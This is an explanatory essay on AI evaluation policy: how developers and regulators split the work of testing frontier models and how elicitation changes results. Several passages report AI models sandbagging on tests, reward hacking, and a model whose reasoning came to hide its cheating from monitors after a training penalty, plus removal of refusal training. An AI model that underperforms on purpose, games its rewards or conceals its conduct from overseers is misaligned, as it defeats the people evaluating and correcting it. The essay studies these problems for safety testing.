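# Why AI developers are better placed than regulators to specify evaluation methods, and how government bodies can compensate

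## Who writes the tests for advanced AI models today

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can stop it from doing. Governments increasingly want evaluations of frontier models, general-purpose models that are among the most capable available, because such a model might help someone break into a power company's network or make a chemical weapon. Today the developers, the companies that train these models, write and run many of the tests themselves. One reason is that whoever writes a test must know how to make the model perform, and the people who built it have most of that knowledge.

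Specialists use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model to show its full ability. It includes wording the instructions well, supplying tools, allowing repeated attempts and sometimes training the model further. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that a model that learned to converse in one fixed layout of messages may fail badly when a tester gives it plain text. The tester then records a score that understates the model's ability. The developer can easily prevent this mistake by publishing the layout, but testers need longer experience with a model to know which tools suit it, or to recognise that a failure came from a broken test rather than a weak model.

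Even so, only some of the decisions in writing a test depend on knowledge of the model, so the developer is not necessarily the right one to write the whole test.

### The six parts of an evaluation method

An evaluation method is the full recipe for a test. Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could hack into a company without human help. The method for that test might look like this (the numbers are invented):

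| Part | What it fixes | In the hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The harm at issue | A model breaks into a company's network on its own |
| Tasks | What the model must do | Start from one employee's account on a simulated network and copy a file from a guarded server |
| Elicitation | How hard the testers try to bring out the model's ability | Standard hacking tools, a scaffold (software that gives the model memory and a working loop), 20 attempts, a set computing budget |
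| Scoring | What counts as success | The share of attempts in which the model obtains the file |
| Threshold | The result that calls for action | Two successes in 20 |
| Reporting | Who learns what | Officials get the full logs; the public gets the score and the test conditions |

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides an evaluation into seven elements: the target of the evaluation, the task, the system under test, the inputs, the grading of each output, the measurement and the analysis of results. Elicitation is not a separate element. It falls partly under the system's "operational context", which covers tools and computing budget, and partly under prompting techniques. The framework includes no threshold and doesn't need one, since it describes how to measure a capability, which can be done before anyone has decided how much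 capability is too much.

That decision is a value judgement, and so is the choice of which risk to test for. El Filali and Bedar similarly distinguish risk assessment, which identifies possible harms and sets what an organisation will accept, from evaluation, which checks whether failures occur, how often and under what conditions. A shop that tests its own customer-service chatbot can reasonably set the limit, because it bears much of the loss if the chatbot misbehaves. With a model that can hack, the losses fall on hospitals, banks and others who never agreed to the limit. Two successes in 20 might look tolerable to a company with a launch date and intolerable to a hospital. Technical skill with the model does not determine which of them is right, and the public has a claim to decide through its institutions.

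Tasks and scoring are mostly technical, and catching faults in them takes engineering. For example, El Filali and Bedar explain that a test measures guesswork if the instructions for a task leave out a file's location but the grading software expects the file in one particular place.

Elicitation is also technical, but how much effort testers should put into it depends on which attackers the public wants protection from. An official probably cannot say which scaffold gets the most out of a given model, but can say whether the test should imitate a teenager with a free afternoon or a foreign intelligence service with a large budget and months to spend. That choice affects how many attempts and how much computing time the testers should allow.

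Reporting a test result involves a political decision about whether the public may see it, and there can be good security reasons for withholding details. It also involves a technical judgement about what readers need to know to interpret the result. Carro and colleagues note that outsiders' ability to scrutinise an evaluation depends partly on how well its makers documented it. For example, a score of 10% on the hacking test means little without knowing how many attempts the model had or which tools it used.

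### Specifying, running, judging and acting

The question of who should test AI models covers four jobs: specifying the method, running the test, judging what the result means, and acting on the result, for instance by delaying a release or adding a safeguard.

In the US, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, analyses and publishes the data, and sets national safety standards. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), ABC News contrasted this practice with the treatment of AI. An AI developer can write the hacking test for its own model, run it, conclude that the model falls below the threshold, and release it.

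A company can measure a model's dangers correctly and release it anyway. For *Under the radar?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 16 experts from developers, testing companies, universities and civil society. They reported that evaluations did not always lead to meaningful changes in company practice or release decisions. The institute also found that companies could choose which evaluations to conduct, and that existing tests seemed to serve corporate needs or academic curiosity more than the needs of regulators. The sample was small, and the interviews took place in early 2024, before European law required any developer to evaluate a frontier model.

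Developers therefore have the greatest advantage in specifying the technical parts of a method, and a considerable one in running the test. Judging the result also takes expertise, since someone must work out whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test, but that person must also have no stake in the answer. Developers can choose to restrain themselves in response to the result, but only a government can make an unwilling company wait.

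### The public bodies and their powers

Four public bodies often come up in debates over AI testing. Of these, only the EU AI Office can compel a developer to open a model for testing, while the other three need the developer's consent.

The oldest is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Commerce Department. Congress created it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and it took its present name in 1988. NIST does not regulate industries, according to the engineering association IEEE's profile *NIST*. It cannot punish companies for ignoring its AI guidance, so companies follow the guidance because they find it useful or because a customer asks them to.

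The US government's AI testing centre, which is part of NIST, has had three names in about three years. The U.S. Department of Commerce set it up as the US AI Safety Institute in the year after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in a statement from the U.S. Department of Commerce (2025) that complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Super Intelligence*). In line with that wording, the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

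The centre is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but its duties on NIST's page match the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also to work with other federal agencies on developing evaluation methods. In December 2026, for example, NIST was inviting comments on CAISSI's draft guidance for evaluating uplift, the extra ability that a person gains from using a model. The list includes no power to demand a model from an unwilling company or hold up a release.

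Government testers get access to models through agreements with developers. *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (CDO Magazine, 2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after a model's release. A 2026 executive order on the security of advanced AI also relies on developers to volunteer their models for testing before release, according to Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside*.

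On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date on which companies would begin using it (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). Some secrecy about test questions makes sense, because a developer who has seen them can train a model to pass. But if the whole framework is withheld, outsiders cannot tell who wrote the method or what result would cause concern. In September Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November, ABC News reported, the administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

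The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025, is a government body that tests frontier models. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, its access to models, like that of its American counterpart, grew out of voluntary commitments that the two governments secured from major AI companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute considered this arrangement too weak, and argued that national regulators would need new powers to scrutinise models independently and possibly to block the release of those that appear unsafe.

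The EU AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models itself under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act. The Office is part of the European Commission, which established it by a decision of 24 January 2024. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It may now demand information, request access to a model for evaluation and require a developer to reduce a risk. It may also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the European Commission in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

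These powers match the four jobs fairly well. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) covers them article by article. Article 91 lets the Office collect documents, including the developer's own account of its testing. Article 92 lets it run its own evaluation, or use independent experts, when the documents are insufficient or its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. Article 93 lets it order measures, and Article 101 provides for fines. Compelled access could be extensive. A draft of the procedural rules mentions source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model and the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

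The European Commission calls technical dialogue with developers its tool of first choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, and asked developers of the most advanced models extra questions about their duties to evaluate and reduce risk. A request for information is the mildest of the Office's powers. Officials learn what a developer did, but they still rely on the developer's own tests.

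### A duty to test, with the method left open

The EU can compel developers to test their models, but the law states this duty in very general terms. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the frontier models, to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. For the hacking test, the article does not specify the starting account, the number of attempts or the score that should cause concern. A voluntary code of practice adds detail, and most of the relevant developers have signed it.

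El Filali and Bedar find the same pattern in the United States. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework calls for documented test sets, metrics and tools but doesn't specify how much evaluation is enough. In its guidance on AI in regulatory decisions, the Food and Drug Administration asks for evidence suited to the intended use but sets no fixed performance thresholds. These three examples are not a survey of the world's laws, and only the EU's AI Act is binding. Still, El Filali and Bedar plausibly suggest that regulators avoid detailed rules because evaluation changes quickly and depends on how each system works, so such rules would soon be out of date.

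Developers' inside knowledge of their models is a good reason to let them choose the scaffold and the number of attempts. It is a much weaker reason to let them set the threshold, which does not require that knowledge. But a general duty to evaluate does not separate technical decisions from public ones, so developers end up setting the threshold as well.

Legal access solves only part of the government's problem. Officials who obtain a model's weights must still choose the tools, write the instructions and decide how long to keep trying. If they do this badly, the model will look safer than it is.

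## How the choice of elicitation changes a test result

Testers have moved a model's score on the same tasks by anything from a fraction of a point to 30 points or more by changing only the elicitation. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways of improving a finished model and estimated that most raised test scores as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, and a few as much as a twentyfold increase. The models in that survey are long obsolete, but UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives the same range in explaining why elicitation deserves so much work.

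Elicitation choices range from the wording of the instructions, which costs almost nothing to change, to further training, which can cost millions of dollars. The choices also interact. For example, a good tool does little for a model that runs out of computing time before using it.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

A prompt is the text that tells the model what to do. In the hacking test described earlier, a bare prompt might say only that the file is on a guarded server. A fuller one might tell the model to map the network first, keep a list of the passwords it finds and check that it has copied the right file. These instructions don't reveal any secrets, but they can keep a capable model from failing through disorganisation.

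The best prompt wording depends on the habits a model acquired in training. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex, the coding programs built by the models' own developers. Both programs come with elaborate prompts, which include advice to keep to-do lists on long tasks. In one run, Opus 4.5 drew up a four-step plan, recognised only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. GPT-5 often finished by offering further help, although there was no user to accept it. Such habits may suit a programmer working with the model, but they can waste effort in an unattended test.

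Tools determine what a model can do in a test. For example, a model needs a command line to attempt to break into a computer system rather than only describe how. The computer running the tools also affects the score. Anthropic ran one Claude model on the same tasks with the same scaffold under six different limits on computing resources, and success rates rose as the limits loosened. Under the strictest limit, a momentary spike in memory use could shut down an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded.

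Scaffolds differ in how they organise the model's working loop. In ReAct, a simple and widely used scaffold, the model picks an action, receives the result and picks another. METR's Triframe is more elaborate. Before each step, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then runs only the top-rated action.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models on 139 general-assistant questions, which require work such as searching the web and reading files. One scaffold was ReAct, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a complete plan before acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, excluding runs affected by a software fault. Counting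 those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points.

No scaffold was best for every model. On the harder questions, the planner-actor-rater design beat ReAct for the Claude models but not for GPT-5.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini did best when it planned first and acted afterwards. Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, gained the most from the structured designs on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Starace acknowledges that ReAct came with a different set of tools, which may explain some of the gap between it and the other designs.

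Other comparisons found much smaller effects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that success rates for two models in three open-source scaffolds differed by 0 to 8 points, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and testers count them to measure how much computing an attempt uses. Wasted tokens raise the cost of testing, and when the budget is tight they probably lower the success rate too.

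### Repeated attempts

A model's output varies from run to run, so a model that fails once may succeed on the next try. Suppose each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and no attempt affects another. The chance that all of k attempts fail is then (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Say that the model in the hacking test has an 8% chance of obtaining the file in one attempt. The chance of ten failures in a row is 0.92^10, or about 43%, which leaves about a 57% chance of at least one success. A better scaffold might raise the chance per attempt to 20%:

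| | One attempt | Ten independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scaffold, p = 0.08 | 8% | about 57% |
| Better scaffold, p = 0.20 | 20% | about 89% |

Suppose officials decide that a model needs extra safeguards if it has at least a 50% chance of obtaining the file. A tester who allows one attempt will report that the model is below the threshold, whichever scaffold it has, while a tester who allows ten will report that it is above. Both calculations are correct, but the results differ because nobody specified how many attempts the threshold allows.

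The threshold in the earlier table specifies a number, two successes in 20 attempts, but whether a model reaches it depends heavily on chance. A model with an 8% chance of success per attempt would reach it in about 48% of such tests, so two honest testers could easily get opposite results. With the better scaffold, the model would reach it in about 93% of tests.

Attempts are seldom fully independent, so the formula can err in either direction. For example, a model tested on many simulated networks might have a 16% chance per attempt on half of them and no chance on the other half, which have a defence it can never get past. Its average on a single attempt is still 8%. Over ten attempts, its chance rises to about 83% on the first half and stays at zero on the rest, for an average of about 41%. That is below the 50% threshold, but applying the formula to the 8% average gives a result above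 it.

If the model carries notes from one attempt to the next, the error is in the opposite direction, and the estimate is too low. If the model's chance of success started at 8% and rose by two percentage points after every failure, it would have about an 85% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A tester who wants to know what the model can achieve in ten attempts therefore has to decide what it may remember between them, and then run all ten.

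In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by UK AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated submissions and feedback change test scores. They let six models from Anthropic and OpenAI submit answers repeatedly, either telling the model whether each answer was correct or telling it only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the extra submissions added about 25 points when the model was told whether it was correct and 9 when it wasn't. Such feedback is often realistic for hacking, because an attacker can see whether a stolen password works, but someone planning a laboratory experiment may have to wait weeks for a result.

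McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total computing budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short attempts raised the average chance of at least one success from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, they raised it only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did better with one long attempt. That part of the study used only 12 problems, so the result for any one model is uncertain. But on all five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), the gain from short attempts tended to be smaller for newer models. A rule requiring ten short attempts may therefore suit one generation of models but lower the scores of the next.

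### Computing time per attempt

Extra computing time lets a model detect a mistake and try another approach. Testers still cap the number of tokens it can use, because long attempts cost more and a common limit makes models easier to compare. Until late 2025, the cap had little effect on hacking test results, because most models stopped making progress well before they reached it.

Recent models can now make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget, according to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes tests the institute ran with the security company Irregular. The models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. That is a small sum for a government or a criminal gang, though the total grows quickly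 when testers need many tasks and several attempts at each.

UK AISI illustrates the danger with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. Over ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 40% at the lower limit and 97% at the higher one. The model would again fall on opposite sides of the 50% threshold, this time only because of the token limit.

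A low token cap understates models' abilities most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete hacking tasks that would take a person about two hours, with an 80% success rate. With 50 million, the estimate was 14 hours. The most serious attacks are likely to be long, and on one simulated company network no model finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

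More computing time helps much more on some tests than on others. When McFadyen and colleagues increased the limit on FrontierMath from 1 million tokens to 10 million, scores rose by about 12 points on average. Nearly doubling an already large limit on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, added 0.3 points, and a vastly larger limit did equally little on HealthBench, which tests medical answers. The most likely explanation is that extra time helps when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying out an exploit.

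The useful number of tokens also depends on the model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the study levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On UK AISI's collection of hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Their scores on that test therefore show a minimum level of ability, and nobody yet knows how much higher the scores would have gone with more tokens.

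### Refusals and further training

Developers train their released models to refuse dangerous requests. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a refusal normally counts as a failure, even if the model could have answered. Testers who want to measure ability therefore use a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse or has had that training reversed. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that this is convenient because a developer can use one version to test for many dangerous abilities. The alternative is to fine-tune the model separately for each ability, which takes much more work.

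OpenAI did both before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find the most harm that a capable adversary could do with it. Their imagined adversary had technical expertise, strong training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

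OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while maintaining the model's general ability. For biology, it then trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialised questions. Early experiments had shown that the model was weakest at finding errors in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI used another of its models to plant errors in published procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

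Retraining had a large effect on the biology results. On one set of long-answer questions about biological threats, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused them all, while the retrained model scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%. It still did worse than human experts at correcting laboratory procedures.

The same approach achieved very little in cybersecurity. The team trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles, but its gain on harder puzzles was within the margin of error. One reason is that the original model had never refused these tests, so the anti-refusal training had no hidden ability to release. Browsing didn't help much either. The model didn't use the browser in 74% of attempts, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Other methods, such as imitating a stronger model's successful attempts or picking the best of several possible next steps, added at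 most four points.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. A model with an independent 8% chance on every puzzle would need only 17. The estimate for gpt-oss is higher because real puzzles vary in difficulty, as the imaginary networks above did, and extra tries don't help with puzzles the model can't solve. An attacker could make 367 tries when searching published code for flaws on a private computer, but that many attempts to break into a live network would probably set off an alarm.

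The retrained model still scored below OpenAI's older o3 on almost every test, which contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI had good reason to test thoroughly, since it could not withdraw the weights later. It also had unusual resources. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the fine-tuning drew on the company's "field-leading training stack". Wallace and colleagues still warn that they may have missed some ability because their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple, so even a well-resourced test by the developer does not establish the most a model can do.

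The conclusions a tester can draw from fine-tuning depend on whether it reveals an existing ability or teaches a new one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied this by deliberately hiding abilities, training models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. The password restored the ability, so the researchers knew what a tester without it should find. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough to recover the full ability.

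In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at UK AISI and its partners prepared five models, some with hidden abilities, and another team had to tell which were which. "Sandbagging" means that a model performs below its real ability in a test. In 160 hours of work with prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, the second team classified one of the five correctly. Prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden abilities, but fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task did so every time.

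The investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly, because training sometimes improved the honest models too. This is a serious problem for testers trying to catch a sandbagging model, but a minor one for those who only want to know how capable an attacker could make a model.

Other research supports the idea that a small amount of training can bring out an ability a model already has. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the billions in a typical model, could recover up to half of the improvement that came from training all of them. Training a few thousand to tens of thousands recovered 95%. *Bits That Count* gives a possible way to tell whether training brought out an existing ability or taught a new one, because bringing out an existing ability often takes only a tiny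 amount of information and teaching a new one takes more.

These findings suggest that fine-tuning can be an easy substitute for skilled prompting if the demonstrations match the task. In the experiments by Taylor and colleagues, neither training on different tasks nor training the model not to refuse restored the hidden abilities. Correct demonstrations of a dangerous task may be hard to obtain, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that none may exist once a model is better at the task than any person. Artificially locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model that came to hide an ability in some other way.

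### Why a written protocol goes out of date

A government could prescribe all of these choices in a document, for example ReAct, ten attempts, 2.5 million tokens and a helpful-only model. That would make tests comparable, but over time the results would become a less accurate measure of what the models can do.

UK AISI's own token limit is an example. For models released over the past year, the length of hacking task they can handle grew an estimated 60% or so faster when tested with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Officials who relied on the lower limit would have underestimated both the models' ability and how fast it was growing. AISI then found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on its longest tasks, even with the low limit. A higher limit would have made little difference on those tasks, so the institute needed harder ones.

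Test software also goes out of date. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that models carry out through a command line, fixed 28 of the 89 tasks. According to Snorkel AI, some relied on outside software that had since changed, some had resource limits too tight for valid solutions to finish, and some had instructions that did not match the automatic checks. Anyone who ran the older version exactly as specified would have recorded failures that the model did not cause.

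A regulator can update a token limit or repair a task once someone has spotted the problem, but it is harder to write down how to spot it. METR once spent two to three weeks of engineers' time tuning scaffolds for two models. Much of this kind of work is reading transcripts, guessing why an attempt failed, changing something and running it again. When METR examined tasks where Claude Code and Codex had done badly, it found the scoring software had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks.

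Elicitation lessons often apply to only one model. The OpenAI team found that gpt-oss misjudged how long its tools would run, underused hints and abandoned promising approaches too soon. A tester who knows this can explain the time limits in the prompt or have the scaffold prompt the model to reconsider before giving up. These remedies might be useless or even harmful for the next model. A protocol can record them, but the more valuable skill is recognising from a transcript that a model needs them. UK AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods transfer poorly across models and tasks. Its checklist covers experimental design and common failures, while a working group continues to develop the more intuitive parts.

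Developers have an advantage in elicitation because their staff have usually run a model thousands of times before an outsider first sees it. This advantage comes from experience with one particular model, so an outsider with enough time and access can acquire much of it.

### When outsiders get more out of a model

If developers understand their models best, they should usually get the highest scores from them. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard they do, though not by much. GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, a scaffold from the benchmark's makers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so Claude Code's lead over Terminus 2 could be chance.

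R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) compares OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.5, 88.0%, with results of about 81% to 83% that Anthropic published for the same model in a simpler scaffold. As a competitor, Anthropic has little reason to spend weeks getting the best performance out of GPT-5.5, so the gap may reflect differences in effort as much as in knowledge of the model.

METR found no clear advantage for the developers' scaffolds. It resampled its results to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is about even, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. METR had not optimised its own scaffolds for either company's models, although it already knew that Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

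In some cases outsiders have gotten much better results from a model than its developer's own product did. *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (Vaughan, 2026) cites leaderboard entries from the benchmark's previous version, on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 74.7% in Terminus-KIRA, a scaffold from outside the company. Claude Code is a product for programmers who check in on the work, so Anthropic might have been able to score higher than 58.0% in an unattended test. Still, the gap shows that a developer's standard product is an unreliable guide to what its model can do.

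In a more striking case, from mathematics, outsiders used one method on three companies' models. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* describes a procedure in which a model writes a proof, then repeatedly checks it for errors and repairs it. With this procedure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The paper compares this with accuracies of 32%, 21% and 38% in an earlier evaluation, which already chose among several answers from each model. A third party had run that evaluation, so the outsiders did not beat the developers' own best efforts, but they uncovered a great deal of ability without inside knowledge of the models.

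Developers have also found weaknesses in one another's tests. In 2024 Google's Project Naptime reran part of CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark from Meta, which had made no real effort at elicitation. With basic techniques, the Google researchers raised the score on one class of tests from 5% to 100%. Nothing suggests that Meta held back deliberately, but a reader of the original result would have underestimated the danger.

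The outsiders in these cases had advantages that a government tester may lack. They worked on tasks with clear right answers, mostly used models that were already public, and could keep trying as long as they liked. A leaderboard also shows the winners among many competing scaffolds, some of which will have scored well by luck. A tester who has two weeks before a release and a model that still refuses dangerous requests is in a much weaker position.

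The evidence therefore supports giving developers a large part in choosing the elicitation for a new model, especially when that involves fine-tuning, but not treating their score as the model's limit. A sensible minimum would be to also run the same tasks in the strongest public scaffold, with a larger token budget, and take the higher result.

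## What developers know about their models that outsiders do not

Outsiders can learn to get the best results from a model by working with it, but this won't show them what text the developer trained it on or what behaviour the developer rewarded. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely control the evaluation process because they hold this private information. Developers decide what gets tested, who tests it and how much of the result the public sees.

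### Private information that affects a test

A model may have seen a test in its training data. If someone had published a solution to the simulated network in the hacking test, and the developer had unknowingly trained the model on it, the model might obtain the guarded file by recalling the solution. Its score would then overstate what it could do on an unfamiliar network. The developer can search the training data for the solution, while an outsider can only look for hints, such as the model naming a server before it has found it.

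Developers can also tell from the training data which dangerous subjects a model was trained on. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that a list of excluded topics gives testers a rough idea of what the model might have learned, and that estimates of how much sensitive material got past the filters would help them target particular abilities. As of January 2026, they had found no frontier developer that gave evaluators more than that rough information.

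Developers also keep copies of a model from various points in its training. A tester could run the hacking test on several of these copies to see how fast the ability was growing, and whether the last stage of training had removed it or only taught the model to refuse.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary. In a test involving a guarded server, for example, the full text can show whether the model failed to find the server or found it and chose not to go on. The full text also helps testers catch cheating. In 2025 OpenAI used GPT-4o to watch another model for cheating on programming tasks. According to *CoT Monitoring*, a monitor that could read the model's reasoning detected cheating much better than one that saw only its actions and outputs.

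Developers can see from internal usage logs what happens outside tests. If customers keep getting past a safeguard by posing as security staff, a tester can start with that trick. But Kalkar and colleagues note that often nobody collects information about how AI tools behave in real use, even when the developer runs the service.

A developer's staff also know a model's quirks, such as gpt-oss's tendency to misjudge how long its tools would run. Developers can easily pass on some of this knowledge. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, OpenAI supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex.

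A developer may also have a stronger, unreleased model. It can use that model to check whether a task that every public model fails is solvable, and to estimate how soon a test will become too easy. Outsiders who don't know about the stronger model could spend months writing tasks that this model can already do.

### How a training penalty made a model's reasoning misleading

How far a tester can trust a model's reasoning depends on how the developer trained the model, even though reasoning looks like the easiest of these items for an outsider to use, since anyone can read it. A small training run at Google, which was not part of any production model, illustrates this.

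During the run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for cheating to the model's written reasoning. Cheating here means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task or its grading, which specialists call reward hacking. The model came to write about cheating less, but it did not cheat less. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October 2026. The first two rows take the level at the start of training as 100:

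| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Words about cheating in the reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Signs of cheating in the solutions | 100 | 126 |
| Share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

A tester who measured cheating by how often the model's reasoning mentioned it would have thought that cheating had fallen by 61%, even though signs of cheating in the solutions had risen by 26%.

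Someone reading each piece of reasoning closely would have caught about 89% of the cheating at the start of training but only 64% at the end. If cheating rose in line with the signs of it, there were 126 cases at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number missed rose from about 11 to 46.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes another comparison from the report. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheating about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

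An outsider with only the finished model could not have made that comparison or seen how the reasoning had changed. They could still have checked the solutions against the reasoning and found that more than a third of the cheating went unmentioned. But that takes a lot of work, and few testers would do it without a reason to suspect a problem.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Outsiders cannot easily confirm that a developer follows such a policy. Yet a tester would only need to know if a penalty had reached the reasoning, which the developer could disclose in one sentence that would help a competitor very little.

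### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels, each deeper than the last. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers material other than the model. Kalkar and colleagues would also let evaluators interview the developer's staff.

| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
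| Public product | The model on sale, with its safeguards and usage limits | Run tests after release, though safeguards may hide some abilities |
| Black-box | Prompts and outputs before release, sometimes with full reasoning, earlier versions or a helpful-only version | Try prompts, scaffolds, repeated attempts and ways around the safeguards |
| Grey-box | The probability of each token, some of the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning on the tester's own data | Measure rare outputs and train the model to reveal hidden abilities |
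| White-box | The weights and all internal activity | Inspect and alter the model's internal workings |
| Outside-the-box, with interviews | Source code, training data, internal test results and conversations with staff | Check the developer's claims and find out how it trained and tested the model |

Grey-box access can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box tester would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who can see each token's probability can multiply the probabilities along that answer to calculate how likely it is. This works only for an exact wording. An attack on a simulated network can succeed in countless ways, so a tester still has to run the attempts.

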